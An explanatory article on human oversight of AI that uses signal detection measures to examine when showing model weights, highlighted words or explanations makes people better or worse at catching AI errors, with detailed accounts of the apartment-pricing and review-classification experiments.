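# When More Information About an AI Model Makes Overseers Worse at Catching Its Mistakes

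## What overseers are shown and how error detection is measured

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system produces or does and step in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task, and treats catching errors as one of the main ways to reduce them. An overseer is a person who must decide whether an AI system's output or action is acceptable, such as a radiologist reading a scan that an AI tool has marked up or an office worker checking an order that an AI agent has filled in.

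Overseers often see model information, which is anything an interface shows about the model or its working beyond the output itself. People commonly expect this information to help, since a person who can see how a model works should notice sooner when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues write that transparency, explainability and information about uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight. The European Union's AI Act puts a version of this idea into law. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The text on the Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. The rules apply to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III from 2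 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Experiments have often contradicted the expectation that more information about a model helps overseers catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), people pricing apartments who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions. In other experiments extra information changed nothing, and in a few it helped.

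### Kinds of model information

The experiments differ a good deal in what they put in front of people.

| Kind | What the overseer sees | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Model internals | The parts that compute the output, such as the weights that multiply each input | A car insurance quote that lists how much each year of driving experience takes off the price |
| Features | The inputs that counted most towards this output | A spam filter that underlines "winner" and "free" in the message it blocked |
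| Confidence score | A number for how likely the output is to be right | A plant app that answers "oak, 65%" |
| Evidence | Search results and quotations from sources | An assistant that puts a museum's own timetable beside its answer about opening hours |
| Verdict | An AI assistant's own label for the item under review | A checker that marks a sentence in a school essay "inaccurate" |
| Rationale | A written argument, produced by a model, for why its answer is right | A chatbot's explanation of why a home office is tax-deductible |
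| Reasoning trace | The intermediate text a language model produces before its final answer | Two pages of working above the answer to a physics problem |
| Action log | The record of steps an AI agent took, often with summaries and screenshots | The list of pages and clicks by which an agent put a pizza in a shopping cart |

Overseers usually see several kinds of information at once. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking assistant whose full output shows search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score on one screen.

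In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite evidence that a model's reasoning trace need not faithfully reflect the computation behind its answer. Readers tend to assume that it does. The paper also notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the raw trace, so most people who think they are reading a trace are reading a different text.

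Action logs are the longest material overseers are shown. In the pizza task, from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), the log contained a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and a series of screenshots. Few people read a log like this from end to end. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen software developers said they relied on spot-checking and rules of thumb for oversight.

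### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output more often than the person would err without it. Many studies leave out that comparison and count every accepted error, which Raees and Papangelis (2026) call the traditional view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. Under this view, a person counts as overreliant even if they would have made the same mistake alone. Jain and colleagues avoid this by comparing people who had the assistant with people who worked without it on the items the assistant got wrong.

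Underreliance, which means rejecting correct AI output, is also common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with a correct AI answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time. A display that makes people more willing to accept AI output can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the outputs they accept are correct.

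Information can lead people astray through overload or anchoring. Information overload happens when people have more to read than they can attend to and miss what matters. Anchoring happens when a number or answer people have already seen pulls their later judgement towards it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates anchoring with an experiment by Green and Chen, who gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score drew people's decisions towards it but did not make those decisions more accurate.

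Much of the interest in these effects comes from research on scalable oversight, the term for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check unaided. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prefer "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest checking a large number of items. Many of these methods give the overseer an AI assistant, so the overseer must judge the assistant's evidence, arguments and verdicts as well as the original output.

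### Why trust, agreement and accuracy fall short

Stated trust, agreement with the AI and overall accuracy can all go up while people catch fewer mistakes.

Questionnaires measure stated trust, which is only loosely related to how people behave. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between how far participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in what they did. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the advice was good. Stated confidence is not a reliable measure of accuracy either. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the twelve participants felt more confident in their decisions with a redesigned action log, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

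Eight of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review report agreement, the share of AI outputs that the overseer accepts. Agreement measures behaviour, which is an improvement on a questionnaire, but it counts accepted outputs together whether they are right or wrong. Workplaces that keep only a list of approvals have the same problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, points out that such a list looks the same whether the reviewer examined the work or approved it without checking.

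Overall accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments report, is the share of the overseer's judgements that are correct. It combines two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong output (a miss) and rejecting a right one (a false alarm). When most outputs are right, the score can easily depend far more on false alarms than on misses. If 80 outputs in 100 are right, a person who accepts all of them unread scores 80% without catching any of the 20 wrong ones.

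Overseers with the same accuracy can also differ in how many errors they catch. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read a raw reasoning trace and people who read arguments for and against the model's answer both judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The trace readers accepted 76% of the right answers and, by the published figures, rejected about 45% of the wrong ones. The other group accepted 68% of the right answers and rejected about 53% of the wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, the size of that gap is uncertain.

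The relevant measure is the error detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects or flags. It has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, because an overseer who flags every output detects every error.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to study overseers, with errors as the thing to detect. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that every output looks suspicious to the overseer to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, so right and wrong outputs form two overlapping bell curves along a scale of suspicion. The overseer flags every output above some point on that scale.

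Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, which is how *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. It expresses how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, written c, is the point on the scale where flagging begins, and it expresses a general readiness to accept. With H for the error detection rate and F for the false alarm rate:

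d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. At c = 0, the overseer's threshold for flagging an output is midway between the two curves. A higher c means an output must look more suspicious before the overseer flags it.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong, without rationales, and then checks a comparable set with rationales.

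| | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Right outputs flagged | 16 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Outputs accepted | 72 | 90 |
| Overall accuracy | 76% | 82% |
| Error detection rate | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong outputs among those accepted | 8 of 72 (11%) | 14 of 90 (16%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | 1.08 |

Accuracy rises by six points and agreement by eighteen, but the reviewer catches half as many errors. Sensitivity hardly changes, from z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 in the first column to z(0.30) − z(0.05) = −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12 in the second. The reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones about as well as before, but is much more willing to accept both. Accuracy rises because most outputs are right, so the additional acceptances are correct more often than not.

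The formula fails when a reviewer catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. One correction is to add half a case to each count of flagged items and one to each total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. In the example, this gives 1.07 and 1.10. Small counts are a problem with any formula. Participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues each saw four wrong answers, far too few to estimate one person's d′ reliably, so researchers have to pool data across participants.

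Stricter instructions might undo a shift in the criterion, but they would do little for an overseer who has lost sensitivity and needs to be shown something else. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction without using bell curves. They measure the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall separately from the loss from following it on the wrong items.

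Berger and colleagues applied signal detection to real data, including 16 experimental conditions that nearly all gave people some form of explanation. One might have expected explanations to raise sensitivity. The authors found no clear pattern, in sensitivity or in the criterion. (Their labels run the other way from the example above: a "hit" is following correct advice, so a low c means a person who accepts readily.)

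### Three questions for every experiment

The "explanation" shown to overseers can be a few underlined words or a page of argument headed by a verdict. A fair test varies this information while keeping the model's outputs the same, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did by giving every group the same predictions. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. Both the information given before the task and the design of the information shown during it affected how well people found errors.

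The best criterion depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the constructed example, the rationale adds six misses and removes twelve false alarms, so the two effects cancel out if a miss is exactly twice as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is less harmful than that, the reviewer is better off with the rationale. If it is ten times as harmful, as missing a wrong drug dose might be, the rationale does serious damage. Palod and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgement, whether they accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one, so a miss cost participants exactly as much as a false alarm and they had no reason to be especially wary of wrong answers.

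The experiments differ in whether people could check the answer independently. Palod and colleagues made sure that most could not by giving high-school graduates problems from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering institutes, because people who can work out the answer themselves may ignore the explanation. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study could search the web, and an overseer with a log of a pizza order can open the cart to check it. Scalable oversight is by definition about work that people cannot reliably check unaided, so the experiments that prevented independent checking bear on it most directly.

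## Regression weights shown to people pricing apartments

People who price an apartment from a list of its features cannot look up the answer, so they can doubt a model's price only on the basis of those features, general knowledge or what the screen shows about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran four experiments on this task with 3,800 participants in total. They released the results in 2018 and published the final version in 2021 at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. They preregistered each experiment, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

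The model in these experiments was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results. The information people were shown about the model was these weights. They are accurate and complete, since anyone who has them can work out every price the model will give. Unlike a reasoning trace, they cannot misdescribe the model's computation, so if seeing them makes people worse at catching its mistakes, the cause must be something other than inaccuracy.

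### One set of predictions, four displays

The participants lived in the United States and found the job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They priced apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side, nearly all of them real apartments sold between 2013 and 2015. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

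In experiment 1, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of about 250. Four groups had help from a model that used either two features or all eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. The fifth group priced the apartments without a model.

The researchers made sure that all four groups saw the same predictions, apart from one unusual apartment on which the two models differed by $100,000. They fitted the two-feature model first, copied its weights into the eight-feature model and fitted only the remaining six weights. They then rounded every displayed price to the nearest $100,000 and picked ordinary apartments for which the rounded prices matched. Each model explained 82% of the variation in sale prices.

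The two-feature model used bathrooms and square footage:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This works fairly well for most apartments, because homes with more bathrooms are usually larger and better in other ways too. It fails when the number of bathrooms is out of proportion to everything else. For a one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet, the formula gives $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $816,000. With three bathrooms it gives $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more for the same floor space. The eight-feature model has the same bathroom weight and fails in the same way.

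The researchers used this flaw to set traps. Over the four experiments they used three apartments that the models overpriced:

| Unusual apartment | Two-feature model | Eight-feature model | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bedroom, two bathrooms, 750 sq ft ("apartment 11") | $1.2 million | $1.1 million | $649,000 |
| One bedroom, three bathrooms, 726 sq ft ("apartment 12") | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | None (invented) |
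| One bedroom, three bathrooms, 350 sq ft (experiment 4 only) | $1.1 million | Not used | None (invented) |

Apartment 12 never existed, so nobody can say exactly how wrong $1.5 million is. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are confident that it is too high, and their materials support this. The real one-bedroom apartments of 750 to 925 square feet in the experiments sold for between $649,000 and $1.17 million.

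Participants first practised on ten apartments, learning the true sale price after each one. They then priced twelve new apartments. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and entered their own estimate of the sale price. Apartments 11 and 12 always came last, because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake. Everyone earned $2.50, regardless of accuracy.

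### Smaller corrections with the weights in view

The researchers expected people shown two weights to be best at guessing the model's price and most willing to follow it on ordinary apartments. For unusual apartments, they preregistered only that the groups would differ, since understanding the model might help people see where it fails or make them more inclined to follow it. Privately, they expected the visible weights to help.

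As predicted, people who saw two weights were best at guessing the model's price. Their guesses were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups (t(994) = −12.06, p < .001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display made no difference). People who saw eight weights made the largest errors, larger than those of people who saw no weights.

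People who knew more about the model did not follow it more closely. The model was more accurate than the participants on the ten ordinary apartments, so staying close to its prices would have made their estimates more accurate. Estimates differed from the model's price by an average of $155,000 among people who could see the model's two weights, and $151,000 among people given the eight-feature model with its weights hidden (p = .5).

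On apartment 12, showing the weights made people worse at correcting the model's price of $1.5 million. The two groups that saw the weights, including "$350,000 per bathroom", gave average prices of $1.48 million and $1.38 million, while the two groups that didn't see them gave $1.36 million and $1.25 million. Prices were reliably closer to the model's when the weights were visible (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = .003).

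For apartment 11, the distance between people's estimates and the model's price did not differ reliably between the four groups (p = .379). But this apartment had a real sale price, so the researchers could also measure how close the estimates were to it, and people who saw the model's weights were clearly less accurate (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < .001).

The two measures disagree oddly much. For any estimate between the sale price and the model's price, each $10,000 farther from the model's price is $10,000 closer to the sale price, so the measures should agree. They can disagree this much only if many people priced the apartment outside that range, for instance above the model's already inflated figure. A measure of absolute distance counts such an estimate as a correction, even though it moves away from the model in the wrong direction. The error in price is the better guide for apartment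 11, and it favours hidden weights.

The group without a model makes it possible to measure overreliance in the strict sense, where people do worse with a model than without one. On ordinary apartments, the model reduced average error from $331,000 to between $232,000 and $248,000. On apartment 11, however, people with a model were farther from the sale price than people without one (p < .001). Seeing the model's price alone made their estimates less accurate, and seeing its weights as well increased the error further.

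Experiment 2 tested whether New York prices explained the earlier result, since someone from Ohio may not know what a one-bedroom apartment in Manhattan should cost. The researchers divided the prices by ten, which brought them near the American median, and recruited 750 new people. This time they predicted in advance that visible weights would reduce corrections, with a larger reduction for the more unusual apartment.

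| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's price: two visible weights against the other groups | Better, p < .001 | Better, p < .001 |
| Following it on ordinary apartments: two visible weights against eight hidden | No reliable difference, p = .5 | No reliable difference, p = .626 |
| Apartment 11, distance from the model: visible against hidden | No reliable difference, p = .24 | No reliable difference, p = .069 |
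| Apartment 11, distance from the sale price: visible against hidden | Worse, p < .001 | Worse, p = .008 |
| Apartment 12, distance from the model: visible against hidden | Smaller correction, p = .003 | Smaller correction, p < .001 |

The averages for apartment 12 were $146,000 and $136,000 with visible weights and $132,000 and $122,000 with hidden ones, compared with the model's price of about $150,000. In experiment 1, people with two visible weights said they were slightly more confident in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was no longer reliable in experiment 2.

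In experiment 1, people who could see the model's weights departed from its prices more where it was good and less where it was badly wrong. That looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a shift in the criterion, though nobody can calculate d′ or a criterion from these experiments because they had no accept or reject button. The nearest thing to a false alarm is moving away from the model on an ordinary apartment, where its price was usually better than the person's own. A greater readiness to accept any price would have brought people closer to the model there too, but the two groups with visible weights strayed farther from it ($155,000 and $164,000) than the two groups with hidden weights ($144,000 and $151,000). The researchers don't discuss this difference in their text, but their statistical appendix gives it a p-value of .016. Experiment 2 leaned the same way on ordinary apartments,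 less clearly (p = .069).

### Pricing every apartment before seeing the model

Experiment 3 began as another attempt to find out whether people follow a visible model more closely. Its measure was weight of advice, which captures how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first says $1 million, sees a model price of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.4. Ignoring the model gives 0 and adopting its price gives 1.

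The measure needs a first estimate that the model has not influenced, which proved hard to get in a pilot study. People in the pilot priced one apartment, saw the model and its price, revised their estimate and went on to the next. Those who could see the model's two weights soon began to give first estimates close to the model's prices before seeing them (t(239) = −3.42, p < .001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the weights from earlier apartments and were applying $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot themselves.

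The researchers therefore had people price all twelve apartments before they heard of any model. Participants then saw each apartment again, with their first estimate and the model's price, and gave a final figure. The team recruited 1,000 people and dropped one who had technical trouble. A fifth group saw the display of the hidden eight-feature model with the label "Human Expert" in place of "Model". The label did not change how closely people followed the advice.

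With this procedure, seeing the weights no longer made people worse at correcting the model. Those who saw the weights and those who didn't corrected it about equally on apartment 11 (p = .337) and apartment 12 (p = .847).

The preregistered comparison of two visible weights with eight hidden ones again showed no reliable difference in weight of advice on ordinary apartments (p = .205). When all participants were pooled, however, those who saw weights followed the model more closely than those who did not. Weight of advice averaged 0.64 in both groups with visible weights, and 0.55 and 0.60 in the groups with hidden weights (p = .001 in the appendix). In experiment 1, by contrast, people who saw weights followed the model slightly less closely. This pooled comparison is also the only one in which the weights look mildly useful, since people who saw them relied more on a model that was usually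 more accurate than they were and corrected its worst prices no less.

Several things changed along with the early estimates, and any of them could have contributed. People saw each apartment twice and no longer guessed the model's price. While settling on a final figure, they saw their own first estimate, where before they had seen their guess at the model's. They practiced on three apartments instead of ten.

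The pilot also limits how far the result applies to everyday work. Asking reviewers for their own answer first takes little effort, but a reviewer who uses the same model every day resembles the people in the pilot, whose first estimates had already drifted towards the model's. Participants in experiment 3 made all their first estimates before seeing any weights, which a working reviewer can do only once.

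### A message about the unusual apartment

Experiment 4 returned to a single pass through the apartments, with 800 new participants and only the two-feature model. Participants did not guess the model's price. Half of them saw the model's weights. Within each half, some people saw a red message on the unusual apartments that pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The unusual apartments were apartment 12 and the new 350-square-foot one, with an ordinary apartment between them. The researchers measured the signed difference from the model's price, so pricing above the model no longer counted as a correction.

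| Average price given | Weights visible | Weights hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 sq ft, no message (model: $1.5 million) | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | p < .001 |
| 726 sq ft, with message | $1.27 million | $1.27 million | p = .996 |
| 350 sq ft, no message (model: $1.1 million) | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | p < .001 |
| 350 sq ft, with message | $0.89 million | $0.84 million | p = .101 |

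Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no reliable difference between visible and hidden weights when people saw the message. Without it, visible weights again made people's pricing worse, by about $110,000 per apartment.

They tested the effect of the weights separately with and without the message, and they report no test of whether the message changed that effect. Finding a clear effect in one condition and none in the other doesn't show that the message made a difference, because the two effects may be close in size. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics gives different results for the two apartments. For the 726-square-foot apartment, the effect of the weights fell from $110,000 to nothing with the message, a change of about 2.6 standard errors, which would seldom happen by chance. For the 350-square-foot apartment, it fell from $110,000 to $50,000, a change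 of about 1.4 standard errors, which would happen by chance quite often. The message probably cancels some of the harm, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the weights cause harm.

The message was better targeted than any warning in a real product could be, because the researchers knew which apartments the model would misprice and showed the message only for those. They suggest training a second model to flag unusual inputs, but it would miss some and flag many harmless ones, and people might then stop reading the flags. Even with perfect targeting, participants priced the 726-square-foot apartment at $1.27 million on average, more than any comparable one-bedroom apartment in the experiments had sold for.

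### Overload, anchoring or a borrowed rule

The results for apartment 12 fit on one scale if the difference between visible and hidden weights is converted to standard deviations, using the published test statistics:

| Experiment | People compared | Procedure | Harm from visible weights (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | Guess the model's price, then give own price | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | The same, at a tenth of the prices | 0.34 |
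| 3 | 802 | Price every apartment before seeing the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no message | 397 | Give own price, with no guessing | 0.37 |
| 4, with message | 403 | The same, with a warning | 0.00 |

These effects are modest by the usual standards of psychology, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium, but they amount to roughly $110,000 to $125,000 on an apartment priced at $1.5 million.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to information overload, with the weights crowding the screen and making people less likely to notice that an apartment has three bathrooms but only one bedroom. In experiment 3, people had already looked at each apartment on an uncluttered screen, and in experiment 4, the message showed them where to look.

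Anchoring could explain part of the harm in the first two experiments, where people gave their final price with their guess at the model's price still on the screen. People shown two weights guessed well, so for apartment 12 they had a number near $1.5 million in front of them. People with hidden weights guessed lower, apparently because they assumed a sensible model would allow for the odd layout, and this gave them a lower anchor. Experiment 4 removed the guessing and the harm was at least as large as before, so the harm can occur without this kind of anchoring. Everyone still saw the model's own price, which is also an anchor, but it was the same for both groups.

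The evidence for overload itself is weaker. None of the experiments measured attention or workload, for example by tracking eye movements or asking people to think aloud, and the researchers list this as a limitation. Their supporting evidence comes from a later analysis of the first two experiments. People who saw eight weights had the most to read and were the worst at guessing the model's price. On ordinary apartments, their own prices were also the farthest from the model's and had the largest errors. The pricing errors differed by at most $16,000 in experiment 1, about 1% of the average price.

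The results for apartment 12 count against the overload explanation. If a crowded screen hides the extra bathrooms, people who saw eight weights should have done worse than people who saw two. In experiment 1 they did better, giving an average price of $1.38 million, compared with $1.48 million for people who saw two. Experiment 4 also found the harm using only the two-feature model, which displays just two weights and a constant, too little information to be a likely cause of overload.

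The pilot for experiment 3 suggests a different explanation, which the researchers did not test. People may adopt the model's pricing rule. After seeing "$350,000 per bathroom" for several apartments, someone with no firm views on Manhattan property may come to believe that a bathroom is worth about that much. They may well notice that apartment 12 has three bathrooms and think they justify its high price. This would explain why showing two weights did more harm than showing eight, since two are easier to learn. It is also consistent with experiment 3, where people had recorded their own prices before seeing any weights, and with the message that asked people to treat the apartment as an exception. It fits the ordinary apartments less well, because adopting the rule should have brought people closer to the model on those, but this did not happen in experiment 1.

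An additional control group could separate the two explanations. This group would see irrelevant numbers in place of the weights, and just as many of them. If overload is the cause, they should correct the model's price for apartment 12 as poorly as people who see the weights. If people adopt the model's rule, the irrelevant numbers should do little harm. The difference matters to a designer because a tidier screen would reduce overload but make a bad rule even easier to learn.

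### How far the results reach

The researchers measured whether participants detected a mistake by how far they moved their own price away from the model's. A participant who noticed the three bathrooms and decided that they made the apartment luxurious would count as having missed the mistake. One who habitually took 10% off every price would count as having partly caught it. This measures how good the final price was, which is often what matters, but it does not measure what people noticed or understood.

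The experiments had many participants but very few test cases. Apartment 12 appears in all four experiments and provides most of the evidence. Apartment 11 and the 350-square-foot apartment test the same flaw, too many bathrooms for one bedroom. Adding hundreds more participants per group makes the estimate for that flaw more precise but doesn't show that the result holds for other flaws. The models also made some large mistakes on ordinary apartments. The two-feature model priced one three-bedroom apartment $560,000 too low, a larger error in dollars than on apartment 11. The researchers did not analyse corrections of those errors separately, so the findings concern mistakes on strange inputs.

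Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues name further limits. Their participants were lay people in a single short session, with one kind of model and one kind of task. Data scientists or doctors might behave differently, and so might people shown a different pair of features, since some participants may have found a model that ignores bedrooms crude. The eight-feature model gave total rooms a negative weight, which is statistically sound but looks like a mistake.

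Nobody outside the team seems to have repeated the experiments directly, although the team has posted the data and code needed to reproduce every figure and test. In the team's own replications, experiment 2 and the half of experiment 4 without the message, the effect appeared again in new participants and was larger both times than in experiment 1. This is decent evidence that the effect is real for this task.

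Other researchers have reused parts of the set-up for different questions. *(De)Noise* (2024) used the same apartment data to study why human decision-makers are inconsistent with one another. Lab in the Wild's *Price Estimation Test*, an online study open to anyone, has people price Upper West Side apartments, sometimes with an AI's help, and asks how mentally demanding the AI was to understand. A similar question would have been useful in the original experiments, though a rating of effort would not show where people looked.

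*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) comes closest to an independent test. In it, people forecast demand for bikes with a model whose workings were either hidden or shown in plots of how each feature affected demand. Those who saw the plots made somewhat smaller errors on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .09). This does not contradict the apartment experiments, where average errors on ordinary cases also differed little between displays and the harm appeared only on unusual ones.

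Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the weights until someone asks for them, but give several reasons to keep them available. A court or legislature may need to confirm that a sentencing model does not use race or a proxy for it. A small visible model worked best for people who have to predict a model's output or apply it without a computer. Some organisations may be more willing to adopt a simple model that they can read. Almost any of these displays was better than no model for pricing ordinary apartments.

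The researchers found the flaw in their model by reading its weights. They saw that adding $350,000 per bathroom would give absurd prices for a small apartment with many bathrooms, and they designed their test cases to match. Seeing that same weight made participants worse at correcting the mistake. The researchers knew regression, had no deadline and were looking for inputs on which the formula would fail, whereas the participants were paid $2.50 to price a dozen apartments, one at a time.

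## Highlighted words beside a prediction, and explanations drawn on a maze

The weights in the apartment experiments described a whole model. Many explanation tools instead show what mattered for a single output, such as the words that led a program to label a review negative. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested such explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) drew the AI's proposed route on a maze. People who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard.

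### An AI no better than the people using it

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of them the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%. Under those conditions, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's answers raises their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell when the AI is wrong. Guo and colleagues later calculated from the same data that even an ideal decision-maker would gain little by consulting the people as well as the AI.

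If people and the AI are about equally accurate, people don't become more accurate by accepting all of the AI's answers. They can beat the AI only by keeping its right answers and correcting some of its wrong ones. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

To create these conditions, the researchers chose test items on which the AI scored about as well as unassisted people had in a pilot study:

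| Task | Items | AI alone | People alone, in the pilot | Wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 87% | 8 |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 85% | 8 |
| Law-school admission test (LSAT), four options | 20 | 65% | 67% | 7 |

They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation supporting either the AI's answer alone or its two most likely answers. An adaptive version included support for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

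For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words. A method called LIME chose them by estimating how much each word contributed to the prediction, and one extra group saw phrases a researcher had picked by hand. The team found no program that could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers shortened explanations from a test-preparation book to at most two sentences and wrote equally confident arguments for the wrong options.

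Participants learned after every item whether they had answered correctly. They earned 5 cents for each correct review and a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score nobody could reach by copying the AI.

People judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Accuracy was 88% when the words behind the AI's answer were highlighted, which is not a reliable difference from 89% (p = .24). No form of explanation reliably improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks.

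The averages combine two opposite changes. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw the case for the AI's answer did better than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. A beer review has only two possible labels, so accuracy on the AI's wrong answers equals the error detection rate, which the highlights lowered. Bansal and colleagues give no significance test for this split in their main text, and each task had only seven or eight wrong AI answers. But their pilot on beer reviews, with 50 people per group, showed the same pattern.

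On book reviews, by contrast, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people got those reviews right without assistance. The researchers suspect that participants, who received feedback after each review, saw the AI make obvious mistakes and stopped relying on it. One wrote that they gave up on the AI's advice after two incorrect answers.

Highlights may do harm by directing what people read. In one review, the AI's evidence was a positive opening sentence, and a person who stopped there would miss the negative ending. In a coded sample of 409 comments, 29 people said they used the explanations to skim, and 17 to check the AI's reasoning.

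The confidence score was also hard to improve on. In both review tasks, seven of the AI's eight mistakes fell among the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest, so people who saw the score already had a good idea which reviews to check. Participants still liked the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive highlights rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

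### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong questions

Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations increased blind trust. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT data and found that the overall level of trust accounted for little of the lost performance.

Their method considers the questions on which the person's own answer differs from the AI's and compares four scores:

- R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
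- R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible choice between the two answers each time.
- Rₘ is the ideal decision-maker's score when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- B is the real person's score.

The difference between R and B then splits into two parts, each expressed as a share of what an ideal combination of person and AI could gain:

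reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Suppose a person and the AI disagree on ten questions, with the AI right on five and the person on the other five. Always following either one scores 5, and choosing perfectly scores 10. The person follows the AI on four questions where it is right and two where it is wrong, and scores 4 + 3 = 7. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI six times would accept its five right answers and one wrong one, and score 9. The reliance loss is (10 − 9) ÷ 5 = 0.2 and the discrimination loss is (9 − 7) ÷ 5 = 0.4.

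In the LSAT data, people in every condition followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but the reliance loss was very small and the discrimination loss was large. This may be because, as in the example, following the AI six times instead of five loses at most one question, while there are many ways to choose the wrong six. A general warning would therefore have recovered little of the loss, because people mainly needed help seeing which answers to doubt. The explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

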